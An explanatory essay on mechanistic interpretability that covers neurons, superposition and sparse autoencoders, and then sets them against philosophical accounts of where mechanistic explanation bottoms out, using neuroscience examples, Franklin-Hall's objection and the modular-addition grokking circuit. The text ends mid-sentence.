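# Where mechanistic explanation of neural networks bottoms out

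## The parts of a neural network and the idea of a mechanism

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain how a trained neural network produces its outputs by finding its parts and working out what each one does. Such an explanation divides a system into parts, may divide those parts again, and stops somewhere, but researchers disagree about where it should stop. Many have hoped that a network has a natural lowest level, a fixed set of elementary parts that careful work would uncover. Philosophers who study explanation in biology and neuroscience have usually held instead that the stopping point depends on what the investigators in a field are prepared to take as given.

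### What a network computes

A neural network is a long calculation on lists of numbers. The input, such as a sentence or an image, becomes a list of numbers, which a series of layers then transforms. In the simplest kind of layer, each number in the new list comes from one neuron. A neuron multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the results, usually with a constant called the bias, and applies a fixed function to the total. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative numbers with zero. A ReLU neuron with weights 2 and −1 and no bias outputs 2 for the inputs 3 and 4, because 6 − 4 = 2. For the inputs 1 and 4, the sum is −2, so the neuron outputs 0.

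Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit the training data well, and after that the weights stay fixed. The numbers that the neurons produce, called activations, change with the input. The list of activations at one place in the network for one input is an activation vector. A list of *n* numbers can be treated as a point in a space with *n* dimensions, or as an arrow from the origin to that point. Much of what follows concerns the directions of these arrows.

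Language models use an architecture called the transformer, which *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes in detail. The model receives text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every possible next token. Each token starts as a vector, its embedding. Attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and layers of neurons, called feedforward or MLP layers, process the vector at each position separately. Both kinds of layer add their output to the vector, so at any depth it is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this sum the residual stream. It may have a few hundred dimensions in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. A final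 matrix converts the stream's last state into scores for the next token.

The choice of axes for the residual stream is arbitrary. If we rotated the whole space and changed the matrices that read from it and write to it to match, the model would behave exactly the same, so there is no reason to expect the 300th number in the stream to mean anything by itself. A layer of neurons is different because the network applies ReLU or a similar function to each neuron's total separately, and a rotation would change the result. This is a reason to think that a single neuron might stand for something.

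### Why neurons failed as the unit

Interpretability researchers at first hoped to use neurons and attention heads as their basic parts. This looked reasonable in some image classifiers, where certain neurons responded to curves and little else, but neurons this selective seem to be rare in language models. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. In the vision model Inception v1, one neuron responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. An explanation that used them as its parts would have to list unrelated meanings for each one, and would not show which meaning applied on a given occasion.

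The leading proposal for why this happens is superposition, the representation of more features than there are dimensions. A feature here is a property of the input that the network is supposed to represent, such as "is written in French" or "mentions a dog". The proposal assumes the linear representation hypothesis, that each feature has its own direction in activation space and an activation vector is the sum of the directions of the features present, each scaled by its strength. A space with *n* dimensions has room for only *n* mutually perpendicular directions. If the network represents more features than that, some directions must overlap, so measuring along one feature's direction also picks up a little of the others, which is called interference.

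Interference causes little error when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) work through the smallest case in their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. Two features, each either present (1) or absent (0), share a single number *h*. The first adds 1 to *h* and the second subtracts 1. The positive part of *h* gives the reading for the first feature, and the positive part of −*h* gives the reading for the second. This works whenever at most one feature is present. When both are present they cancel, *h* is 0, and both readings are wrong. If each feature occurs independently on one input in twenty, both occur together on one input in four hundred, and the average squared error, summed over the two features, is 0.005. A code that kept the first feature perfectly and ignored the second would have an error of 0.05, ten times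 as much. The ReLU-style cut at zero is essential, because the best linear reading recovers only half the variance of each feature, however rare the features are.

Larger spaces leave much more room, because the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that training can find such arrangements on its own. They trained small networks to store five artificial features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were dense, the network kept the two most important ones and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in the shape of a pentagon. The experiment shows that superposition occurs in networks whose features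 the experimenters chose in advance. Elhage and colleagues said it was unclear what would carry over to real networks.

Not every polysemantic neuron is a sign of superposition. Shi and colleagues note that if two features lie on perpendicular directions at 45° to the axes of two neurons, each feature activates both neurons, although the features don't overlap and no information is lost. Bricken and colleagues trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and still found polysemantic neurons. They explain this through the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Suppose a neuron is either on or off, and there are four equally common features that never occur together, each predicting a different next token. If the neuron detects only one feature, the average loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it responds to two of them alike, the loss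 is ln 2, about 0.69, so training favours the ambiguous neuron. With or without superposition, the meaningful units, if there are any, need not line up with the neurons.

### Sparse autoencoders

If features lie along unknown directions, one can try to recover the directions from a large collection of activation vectors. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network for this purpose, which learns to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. It has two halves. The encoder takes an activation vector **x** and computes a list of non-negative numbers **f**, one for each entry in the list of directions. The decoder uses these numbers to build an approximation **x̂** of the original vector:

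**f** = ReLU(E**x** + **b**)

**x̂** = D**f** + **c**

Here E and D are matrices of weights, **b** and **c** are biases, and the columns of D are the learned directions. Each pair of an encoder row and its decoder column is a latent, and a latent is active on an input when its number in **f** is above zero. Training minimises

loss = ‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, here in its original L1 form, which grows with the total amount of activity. The experimenter chooses λ to set how much accuracy to give up for a shorter description. The decoder directions must have a fixed length, since otherwise the SAE could avoid the penalty by making **f** tiny and the directions long.

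An example with two dimensions and three latents shows what the two terms do. The decoder directions are (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), spaced 120° apart. The encoder uses the same directions with no biases, and λ is 0.1. If the activation vector is (2, 0), its dot products with the three directions are 2, −1 and −1. ReLU sets the negative numbers to zero, so **f** is (2, 0, 0), the decoder returns (2, 0), and the loss is just the penalty, 0.2. The decoder would also return (2, 0) for **f** = (3, 1, 1), because the three directions add up to zero, but the penalty would be 0.5. Infinitely many values of **f** reconstruct the vector exactly, and among them the penalty is lowest for the one with a single active latent.

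The same example shows two weaknesses. For the vector (2, 0), the loss is lowest at a latent value of 1.95, not 2, because the slightly smaller latent reduces the penalty by more than it increases the reconstruction error. And if the vector is a mixture of the first direction at strength 2 and the second at strength 1, which gives (1.5, 0.87), the encoder computes 1.5, 0 and −1.5, so it gives the first direction a strength of 1.5 instead of 2 and misses the second. Later designs address the shrinkage of latent values by changing how they enforce sparsity. A TopK SAE, for instance, keeps the *k* largest latents on each input and sets the others to zero.

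The experimenter also chooses the dictionary size, which is the number of latents available (3 in the example). The number of latents active on a given input is a separate quantity, written L0, and was 1 in both cases. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained eight SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2 Small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. As the dictionary size increased from 768 to 98,304 latents, reconstruction error fell from 2.72 to 1.14, while the average number of latents active per token stayed between 35 and 44.

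In 2023, Bricken and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic did the work that made SAEs popular. They trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on eight billion activation vectors from a transformer with a single layer of 512 neurons. They studied one dictionary of 4,096 latents closely and argued that its typical latent, unlike the typical neuron, had a meaning a person could state. In 2024 Anthropic researchers applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of the company's commercial models. Researchers at the time hoped that a large enough dictionary would reveal the network's true features. Today they use SAEs for more specific tasks, such as monitoring a model for a concept, steering its output, removing unwanted knowledge, and comparing a model before and after further training. Shi and colleagues judge SAEs useful for detection and intervention in particular settings, and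 treat them as one family of methods among several. Some related methods imitate the computation of a whole sublayer, and others split up the weights instead of the activations.

### Latents and features

If an SAE has a latent for French text, it is still only a hypothesis that the network has a feature for French text. Training the SAE does little to test that hypothesis, because the loss measures how well the SAE copies the activations, not what later layers do with them. Worryingly, Shi and colleagues report that SAEs whose directions barely move from their random starting point score close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. A latent can also fit a description well even if the network doesn't use the property described. To show that the network does use it, researchers have to change the activation along the latent's direction and see whether the network's behaviour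 changes as the hypothesis predicts.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) points out that interpretability researchers use "feature" both for something inside the network, such as a direction, and for the thing in the world it stands for, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers call the first the vehicle of a representation and the second its content. From here on, "feature" refers to the content, and "direction" or "latent" refers to the vehicle.

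Researchers have not settled on which properties count as features. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions in "Toy Models of Superposition". The first counts any function of the input as a feature, which would make "cat plus car" as good a feature as "cat". The second counts only properties that people understand, which would exclude, say, a chemical regularity that a protein-folding model had discovered and chemists had not. They used the third, which defines a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They admitted that this definition is slightly circular. It also leaves open whether a still larger network would dedicate neurons to narrower properties.

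### Mechanisms and components

Features, latents and neurons are all candidate parts of a mechanism. *Thinking About Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) characterised mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes". Philosophers in this tradition have mostly tried to capture how scientists use the word rather than give necessary and sufficient conditions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015). Here, a mechanism consists of parts and their activities, organised so that together they produce some phenomenon. A component is a part whose activity contributes to what the whole does, so what counts as a component depends on the phenomenon. The heart's pumping contributes to the circulation of blood and the sound of its beat does not, though the sound may matter to a physician explaining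 a diagnosis.

A mechanistic explanation of a network describes how it works now, not how training made it that way. It is what the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science calls a constitutive explanation, which decomposes a capacity into components whose organised activities give the system that capacity. If the capacity is answering French questions in French, the components might be a direction that is active on French text, the attention heads that carry this information to later tokens, and the neurons that raise the scores of French words. An investigator could take each of these components apart in turn. Williams and colleagues compare this with neuroscience, where the firing of a nerve cell is a simple activity at one level and, at the next level down, the product of ion channels opening and closing.

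An explanation that divides a system into parts has to stop dividing somewhere, which Machamer and colleagues called "bottoming out". After decomposing their model, Bricken and colleagues asked whether models are in some fundamental sense composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. They stayed agnostic, though the appearance of similar features in different models inclined them to think that features exist beyond any one model. Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has one natural decomposition regardless of what the investigator wants to explain. In SAEs, one latent in a small dictionary often splits into several narrower ones in a larger dictionary, but some researchers still hope to find canonical units, a unique and complete list of features that do not divide further. Does the division stop by itself, at parts that contain no smaller parts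 of the same kind, or do investigators stop it once the parts are good enough for the question they asked?

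## What it means for a mechanistic explanation to bottom out

Biologists regularly have to decide where to stop breaking a mechanism into smaller parts, because nearly every part of a living thing has parts of its own. The philosophical account of bottoming out began as a description of how neurobiologists and molecular biologists make that decision.

### Nested mechanisms

When one nerve cell signals to another, it releases molecules called neurotransmitters. These drift across a narrow gap, the synapse, and bind to receptors on the second cell. The release depends on a change in voltage. The inside of a resting neuron is at about −70 millivolts relative to the outside. When a signal arrives, positively charged sodium ions flow in, and the voltage rises to a peak of about +50 millivolts. Neurobiologists call this rise depolarisation.

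The sodium ions enter through channels, which are proteins in the cell's membrane. Machamer and colleagues describe how one works. Part of the protein is shaped like a corkscrew and has evenly spaced positive charges. Depolarisation spreading along the membrane repels these charges, which turns the corkscrew on its axis and opens a pore. The protein then bends, moving hairpin-shaped loops into the pore from outside the cell. The charges on these loops make the pore selective for sodium, which moves in by diffusion and electrical attraction.

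Mechanisms fit inside one another. The opening of the sodium channel is a component of the mechanism of depolarisation, depolarisation is a component of the mechanism of neurotransmission, and neurotransmission is a component of most larger mechanisms in the central nervous system. In this hierarchy, one thing is at a lower level than another only if it is a component of it, so being smaller is not enough. Craver and Bechtel (2007) point out in *Top-down causation without top-down causes* that a virus is much smaller than the person it infects but is not a component of any of the mechanisms that make up the person.

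Levels in this sense are local. A sodium channel has a place in the mechanism of neurotransmission, but there is no general scale on which to rank it against a muscle fibre in another animal. Povich and Craver, in *Mechanistic Levels, Reduction, and Emergence*, contrast this view with Paul Oppenheim and Hilary Putnam's 1958 proposal that the whole world divides into roughly six layers, from elementary particles to societies, each with its own science. If Oppenheim and Putnam were right, every explanation would go down through the same layers and could end at the same one. If levels are local, each mechanism has its own hierarchy, and we have to find out case by case how many levels it has.

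Some systems have no levels between the whole and its smallest working parts. Povich and Craver give the example of a regular network of simple nodes, where no group of nodes works more or less independently of the rest. A sheet of identical cells, each connected to its neighbours in the same way, would be like this, because any group of cells we picked out would be arbitrary. Povich and Craver expect most evolved systems to have intermediate levels. They follow Herbert Simon, who argued in 1969 that systems built from semi-independent units are more stable, because damage to one unit leaves the others working.

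### Where a field stops

According to Machamer and colleagues, hierarchies of mechanisms end in components "accepted as relatively fundamental or taken to be unproblematic" for the purposes of a scientist, a research group or a field. Those components have mechanisms of their own, but describing them would be irrelevant to what the investigators want to know. Neurobiologists stop at different levels because some mainly study the behaviour of whole organisms, some study the molecules in nerve cells, and others work in between. Their training also affects where they stop, because it concentrates on certain levels. A neurobiologist trained to work with channels can explain why the channel's corkscrew turns by saying that like charges repel, without having to explain repulsion.

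Machamer and colleagues noted that molecular biologists and neurobiologists in 1999 did not usually go down to the quantum level to explain a chemical bond. Results that their accepted mechanisms could not explain rarely forced them to do so. Machamer and colleagues allowed that some problem might require it, and warned that the level a field treats as the bottom may change.

For these two fields, they identified the bottom fairly precisely. The entities are large molecules, smaller molecules and ions, and the activities are of four types:

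- Geometrico-mechanical activities include fitting, turning, bending and pushing. A neurotransmitter fits into its receptor, for instance.
- Electro-chemical activities include attracting, repelling, and forming and breaking chemical bonds, such as the strong bonds that join amino acids into a protein.
- Energetic activities have their source in thermodynamics. When the concentration of a substance is higher on one side of a membrane, the substance diffuses across.
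- Electro-magnetic activities are less common as stopping points in these fields. Examples are the conduction of electrical impulses by nerve cells and the way some marine animals navigate.

The explanation of the sodium channel uses three of the four types: the charges repel each other, the corkscrew turns, and the ions diffuse.

Machamer and colleagues do not derive this list from anything more basic, and they say there is "no logical story" about how these activities came to have their special place. In the seventeenth century, natural philosophers explained things by pushes and collisions. Chemists and electricians later discovered other activities, and scientists came to treat those as unproblematic too. Machamer and colleagues also suggest, without arguing for it, that our senses play a part, since we see things collide and feel ourselves push, pull and turn, and we extend this understanding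 to molecules.

An explanation can be false even if the activity it relies on is unproblematic in this sense. In 1954 the physicist George Gamow proposed that a cell orders the amino acids of a protein by fitting them into holes in the DNA helix. James Watson moved the holes to RNA, a related molecule, because biochemists had found that proteins form in association with RNA and not directly on DNA. Fitting into a hole needed no further explanation. But researchers found that DNA sequences differ greatly between species, while the RNA in ribosomes, where most of the RNA was, hardly differs at all. Such similar ribosomes could not have holes different enough in shape to produce such different proteins. In the mechanism that replaced this one, messenger RNA, a copy of the DNA sequence, sets the order by forming weak hydrogen bonds with the molecules that carry the amino acids. Molecular biologists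 replaced a geometrico-mechanical activity with an electro-chemical one at about the same level of detail. Machamer and colleagues conclude that bottom-out activities make a phenomenon intelligible, whether or not the explanation is correct.

An explanation may also stop because the investigators don't know what comes next. In 1953 the biochemist Paul Zamecnik drew a diagram of protein synthesis that showed the energy source and where in the cell synthesis happens, but no step that put the amino acids in order. Machamer and colleagues call a description like this a sketch. It has a gap that researchers still need to fill, whereas researchers in a field that has reached its bottom see no need to go further, at least for now.

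### Absolute, classical and practical bottoms

Philosophers have made at least three different claims about where mechanistic explanation ends. One is that every mechanistic explanation bottoms out in fundamental physics. Glennan (1996), in *Mechanisms and the Nature of Causation*, argued that mechanisms can explain every law except the fundamental laws of physics. On his theory, one event causes another when a mechanism connects them. Neurotransmitter depolarises the receiving cell, for example, through a mechanism of receptors, channels and ions. The parts of this mechanism also act causally on each other, so each of these interactions must have its own smaller mechanism, and so on down to the fundamental laws, which have no mechanism behind them.

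As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the series might also go on forever. If it ends, it has to end in causation that no mechanism explains, and many philosophers think that the theories of fundamental physics contain no causation at all. Glennan answered that his account works for everything above the fundamental level, whether or not anyone can explain causation at the fundamental level. Povich and Craver leave open whether a hierarchy must have a lowest level, but think that quantum mechanics gives some support to the view that it must. They report an argument that quantum theory no longer describes separate objects below a certain level of organisation, so nothing there can count as a component.

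Each phenomenon may have its own bottom. Kuhlmann and Glennan (2014), in *On the Relation between Quantum Mechanical and Neo-Mechanistic Ontologies and Explanatory Strategies*, argued that quantum mechanics does not undermine mechanistic explanation in classical domains, where things have definite properties such as a location. Their argument relies partly on decoherence, the physical process by which quantum systems come to behave classically. As Povich and Craver summarise it, every local, classical phenomenon therefore has a lowest classical level, where mechanistic explanation bottoms out. Because decoherence is a local process, this level differs between phenomena. Povich and Craver consider the prospects for mechanistic explanation below it unclear. In some quantum systems, the properties of the parts do not appear to determine the properties of the whole. Kuhlmann and Glennan are more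 hopeful that mechanistic explanation can sometimes be extended into the quantum domain, if one relaxes certain classical assumptions.

Machamer and colleagues claim that mechanistic explanations have a practical bottom, which depends on what investigators want to explain and what they are willing to take for granted. They say they are not addressing what the world is ultimately made of. Their claim is compatible with either of the others, because neurobiologists would have reason to stop at channels and ions whether the hierarchy has a lowest classical level or ends in fundamental physics.

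Craver and Bechtel's account of the eye combines two of these ideas. The eye turns light into a pattern of nerve signals. At the next level down, the lens focuses the light on the retina, and the retina converts it into signals. The retina contains cells called rods, whose electrical state changes with the light that reaches them. Inside a rod, light activates a molecule called rhodopsin, which starts a chain of reactions that lowers the concentration of cyclic GMP. This closes sodium channels, and the voltage inside the rod falls. Craver and Bechtel write that one can continue like this until the parts no longer have mechanisms inside them. In a footnote, they add that in practice investigators stop when they reach parts they find unproblematic or lack the tools to go further, and that few explanations cover more than a small number of levels.

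### What limits the choice of parts

Philosophers have proposed two main limits on which parts investigators can choose, even if where an explanation stops depends on their interests. One is mutual manipulability, a test Craver proposed in 2007 for whether something is a component of a mechanism. A physical part of a larger system passes if some change to the part changes what the system does, and some change to what the system does changes the part. Sodium channels pass because blocking enough of them stops the neuron from sending signals, and making the neuron send a signal opens the channels.

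Craver and Bechtel describe how experimenters work in both directions. They remove or damage a part of the brain and look for a deficit in what the animal can do, or stimulate the part and observe the effect on behaviour. They also give people a mental task and use a scanner to see where blood flow in the brain changes. Craver and Bechtel caution that such results are only initial evidence. Removing a background condition can also stop a mechanism from working, even though the condition is not a component.

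Passing the mutual manipulability test is enough to make something a component, but Povich and Craver say that failing it does not rule something out. A component might stay the same while the mechanism works, or it might have a backup, as when a cell has two enzymes for the same job and works normally without one of them. Changing the whole to see what happens to the part is also a problem, because an ideal experiment would change only one thing and watch the other. A neuron consists of its parts, so any change to what it does is already a change to some of them. Some philosophers therefore treat mutual manipulability as a guide to finding components rather than an account of what a component is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two alternative accounts. On one, a component is a non-redundant member of a set of parts that together are enough to produce the phenomenon, even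 if other sets could produce it too. On the other, a component is a link in the causal chain from the mechanism's input to its output.

The other limit, difference-making, concerns how much detail to include. On the philosopher James Woodward's account of causation, one thing is causally relevant to another if an intervention on the first would change the second. Povich and Craver apply this to the action potential, the brief change in voltage that makes a neuron release neurotransmitter. Every action potential consists entirely of particular ions moving through particular channels. Suppose two action potentials raise the voltage at the end of a neuron by the same amount, but involve different ions and channels. Release is equally likely in both cases, and would have been much less likely without an action potential. So the action potential makes a difference to release, but the exact arrangement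 of ions and channels does not, except through its effect on the voltage. Povich and Craver conclude that these details are not causally relevant to the release.

How much detail is relevant depends on the effect we want to explain. To explain why a toxin that blocks sodium channels silences a neuron, we have to mention the channels, not just the voltage. The relevant detail also depends on how finely we describe the phenomenon. Many mechanisms can produce an action potential if we describe it loosely, but there may be only one that fits if we include everything that excites, inhibits or modulates it. William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale argued in 1999 that philosophers overestimate how many mechanisms can produce the same phenomenon, because they describe the phenomenon loosely and the mechanisms in detail. Povich and Craver think a deeper question is whether there is in general one right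 grain, or degree of detail, for describing a phenomenon and its mechanism together.

### Franklin-Hall's objection

The mechanists' account may still be too permissive. Franklin-Hall argues in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints* that it fails to separate good explanations from obviously bad ones. She compares four explanations of why a neuron releases neurotransmitter at one end, the axon terminal, when neurotransmitter reaches its receiving branches, the dendrites.

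The textbook explanation starts in the dendrites. Neurotransmitter binds to channels there, which open and let sodium in. The sodium depolarises the membrane nearby, which opens voltage-sensitive channels that let in more sodium, and the process repeats along the neuron. At the axon terminal, the depolarisation opens calcium channels. Calcium enters, and small packets bind to the membrane and release neurotransmitter.

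Franklin-Hall invented the other three explanations. In one, she supposes that neurotransmitter binding also makes the membrane vibrate slightly, with no effect on the rest of the process. Since the vibration and the calcium entry always occur together, we could say that neurotransmitter is followed by vibration, vibration by calcium entry, and calcium entry by release. In another, she divides the neuron crosswise into four large chunks. A change in the first chunk leads to a change in the second, and so on until the last releases neurotransmitter. The third describes every atom in the neuron and the laws by which the atoms interact. She calls their mistakes a causation error, a carving error and a zooming error, respectively. All four explanations describe organised parts that change in regular ways and connect the same input to the same output, so the definition of a mechanism does not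 distinguish between them.

Machamer and colleagues say that components are whatever a field accepts as relatively fundamental. By that standard, we could say that the textbook explanation is better because it uses the parts that neurobiologists accept. Franklin-Hall considers this a reasonable place to start but a poor answer, because it identifies the parts scientists choose without explaining why those are good ones. She compares it to saying that a species is any group of organisms that taxonomists call a species, which might be true but doesn't help us understand what a species is.

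She also examines Craver's four suggested requirements for real components. Different kinds of instruments should be able to detect them, and researchers should be able to use them to change other things. They should exist under normal conditions, not only in laboratory preparations or diseased cells. They should also have a stable set of properties. Quarter-neurons easily meet the first three requirements. The fourth is more promising, but she thinks it is hard to state usefully. If a part needs only some stable properties, quarter-neurons qualify. If it needs the most stable properties possible, only the basic particles of physics qualify, since proteins, for example, lose their shape outside a narrow range of acidity.

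Franklin-Hall then tries a compromise on the mechanists' behalf. The properties of a component that matter for the phenomenon should be stable in all the conditions in which the phenomenon is stable. For example, if neurons release neurotransmitter across a range of temperatures, the channels must keep opening across that range. But quarter-neurons also pass this test, because a signal can cross the neuron only if each quarter passes it on.

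### How far the two limits answer it

Difference-making rules out the vibrating membrane because, if we could stop the vibration and change nothing else, the neuron would release neurotransmitter as before. The vibration fails the first half of the mutual manipulability test for the same reason. Franklin-Hall accepts that mechanists can borrow an account of causation like Woodward's to deal with such cases, but she objects that they would then add little to our understanding of explanation themselves. Her objection is about who deserves credit, so it does not affect whether the vibration explanation is a bad one.

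Franklin-Hall distinguishes several readings of mutual manipulability and shows that the test does not rule out the quarter-neurons. Changing the input to one quarter can change whether the neuron releases neurotransmitter. Changing how a quarter responds to its input can change how the neuron responds. Exposing the whole neuron to neurotransmitter changes the output of every quarter. The two alternatives to mutual manipulability do not rule out the quarters either, because each quarter is a non-redundant member of a set of parts that produces the release, and each is a link in the chain between the input and the output.

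The two sides are more evenly matched on the atomic explanation. Franklin-Hall describes a view that many mechanists hold, which she calls the cascade view. On this view, we should explain what a mechanism does by its immediate components. What each component does is a different phenomenon and needs its own explanation, one level down. For example, we explain a neuron's release of neurotransmitter by the opening of its channels, and we need a new explanation for how a channel opens. Franklin-Hall raises two problems for this view. First, "immediate component" has no clear meaning until mechanists can say what a component is. Second, mechanists seem to contradict themselves, which she calls the stop problem. They think we gain something by opening up the neuron instead of only recording its inputs and outputs. If so, we should gain even more by opening up the channels and then the atoms, until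 we reach fundamental physics. Someone who thinks explanations should go that far can say that textbooks stop earlier only because human minds can't take in the whole explanation at once.

In a note, Franklin-Hall names difference-making as the mechanists' most promising reply to the stop problem, and refers to another paper of hers for a critique. The reply has some force. Opening up the neuron is useful because it shows us which differences inside it affect whether it releases neurotransmitter. Most further detail about its atoms doesn't affect release, since many arrangements of atoms produce the same voltage. So a gain from going down one level doesn't guarantee a gain from each further level.

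This also helps explain what it means to take parts as unproblematic. When neurobiologists treat a sodium channel as something that opens at a certain voltage, they assume that differences inside the channel matter to what they are explaining only through when and how it opens. They can be wrong, and an anomaly would reveal the mistake. If some neurons failed to signal although their channels seemed normal, and the cause turned out to be a small change in the channel protein, neurobiologists would have to look inside the channel. Franklin-Hall is right that a field's approval of its parts does not make them good ones, but experiments can test the assumption behind that approval.

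Difference-making also has a weakness, which is that it can leave out too much. The details of the channels affect the release only through the voltage, so by the same reasoning we could drop the channels and keep the voltage. If we only wanted to know whether the neuron will release neurotransmitter, we could drop the voltage too and say that it does so when neurotransmitter reaches its dendrites. Mechanists reject this kind of explanation because it leaves the neuron a black box. To avoid this, we have to say which differences we want to explain. If we want to know why the neuron stops signalling when we remove sodium from its surroundings, or when a toxin blocks its calcium channels, we need the textbook parts. The facts about the neuron determine which details matter only after we have chosen the question.

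The same point helps explain what is wrong with quarter-neurons. The quarters do make a difference, since a neuron with a dead third quarter would not send signals. But dividing a neuron this way doesn't help us predict what happens when we take away the sodium or add the toxin, and the division is of little use outside this one kind of cell. Sodium channels work similarly in muscle cells, so what researchers learn about them in one place carries over to others. These are good reasons for neurobiologists to prefer channels, though they depend partly on what neurobiologists want to know. A surgeon looking for the stretch of a damaged nerve that no longer carries signals might divide it into four lengths and test each one.

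## Why the network's arithmetic is not accepted as the bottom

Anyone who has an artificial network's weights can repeat every multiplication and addition between an input and the output, and can change any number along the way to see what happens. Neurobiologists who keep dividing a nerve cell into parts, by contrast, eventually reach parts they can't measure. The arithmetic is the network's computational floor. The transistors that carry it out are at a lower level, but changing the chip doesn't change the output as long as the arithmetic comes out the same.

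*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) contrasts researchers' complete access to a network's arithmetic with the situation in brain research. It adds that interpretability researchers still have little agreement on an overall framework, so this access hasn't settled what an explanation of a network should look like.

### A complete description without understanding

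In *ReLU MLPs Can Compute Numerical Integration*, Yip, Agrawal and Gross print part of a small network's arithmetic. The list begins with ReLU(0.530x − 1.135y + 0.253) and ReLU(−0.164x − 1.100y + 0.205), where x and y are inputs, and continues in the same way. Each entry is easy to follow, but someone who read the whole list would still not know what the network was doing.

In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) described the same problem in networks that recognise images or play Go. They had all the weights and could inspect any activation, yet neither they nor anyone they knew felt they understood how the networks worked. They concluded that, at least so far, people have needed a compact description to understand something. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules in order of importance will never lose. Nobody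 has found a similarly short list of rules for Go. Lillicrap and Kording also suggested that a good description of a network would let us write a working network directly, without training it. We can copy an image classifier by copying its weights, but that doesn't help us write a different one.

We understand the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers, from its transistors up to its overall behaviour. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied the methods of neuroscience to it. Engineers had already mapped its 3,510 transistors from photographs, and their simulation was accurate enough to run the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Jonas and Kording fixed each transistor in the "on" position in turn and checked whether each game still drew its first frame. Fixing 1,565 of the transistors made no difference, fixing 1,560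 stopped all three games, and fixing 186 stopped only one. These 186 belong to simple general-purpose circuits, such as those that add numbers, but a neuroscientist might conclude from the results that some of them were Donkey Kong transistors. Other transistors responded strongly to the brightness of the last pixel drawn, although their function had no direct connection with brightness.

Engineers explain the chip differently. It repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and changes the contents of a few small stores called registers. One unit does the arithmetic. It contains an adder, which consists of one-bit adders, which consist of logic gates, which consist of transistors. This explanation works because it describes the levels above the transistors as well as the transistors themselves. Jonas and Kording had complete data on the transistors, but their analyses did not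 recover those higher levels, which shows that complete knowledge of the lowest level can leave us without an explanation. They blamed the methods, and thought the results would have been more useful if they had controlled which instructions the chip was executing. However, people designed the chip in modules, and nobody designed the inside of a trained network, so the example doesn't show that every system has a good description at a higher level.

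### The case for stopping at the arithmetic

One could reasonably reply that the arithmetic is the bottom, and that our dissatisfaction with it doesn't show that anything is missing. Machamer and colleagues held that explanations end in activities a field takes as unproblematic, and multiplication is as unproblematic as any activity. The arithmetic is also exact, while every shorter description of a network is approximate. Lillicrap and Kording give a reason to doubt that a good shorter description exists. Much of the information in a capable network consists of unrelated facts about the world, such as that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them. Such facts don't follow from a few principles, so a description that left them out would perform worse. At the time, researchers could not readily compress networks trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs,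 below about 100,000 adjustable numbers. If the weights are already close to the shortest accurate description, there is no better one to find. Lillicrap and Kording concluded instead that we should explain how training produces the network, but that explanation doesn't tell us how the finished network works.

The exactness of the network's arithmetic is a weaker reason to stop there than it seems, because we would have to compute the output for every input to learn what the network does in general. A language model with a 50,000-token vocabulary has about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token inputs. The weights also contain detail that doesn't affect behaviour, such as the arbitrary choice of axes for the residual stream.

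The argument from incompressibility is the stronger one, and it may hold for much of what large models have memorised, but it is weaker when the task is simple. Lillicrap and Kording expected good models of simple cases, such as the reflex that keeps our eyes steady when we move our heads. Modular addition is even simpler, so a network that has learned it ought to have a short explanation.

### Addition on a circle

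To add two numbers modulo *p*, we add them and keep the remainder after dividing by *p*. For example, 100 + 50 modulo 113 is 37. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons on addition modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network quickly learned the training pairs but got most of the others wrong. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to get nearly all of the others right too. Researchers call this delayed success grokking.

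From the dimensions that Nanda and colleagues report, the network has about 227,000 weights and biases. They found that most of this arithmetic serves a short procedure. Let *w* = 2π*k*/113 for some whole number *k*, which they call a frequency. The embedding converts the input *a* into cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), which are the coordinates of a point on a circle, and does the same with *b*. The attention heads and neurons then combine them according to two identities from school trigonometry:

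cos(*w*(*a*+*b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*)

sin(*w*(*a*+*b*)) = sin(*wa*)cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*)sin(*wb*)

The result is the point for *a* + *b*. The last matrices give every possible answer *c* a score:

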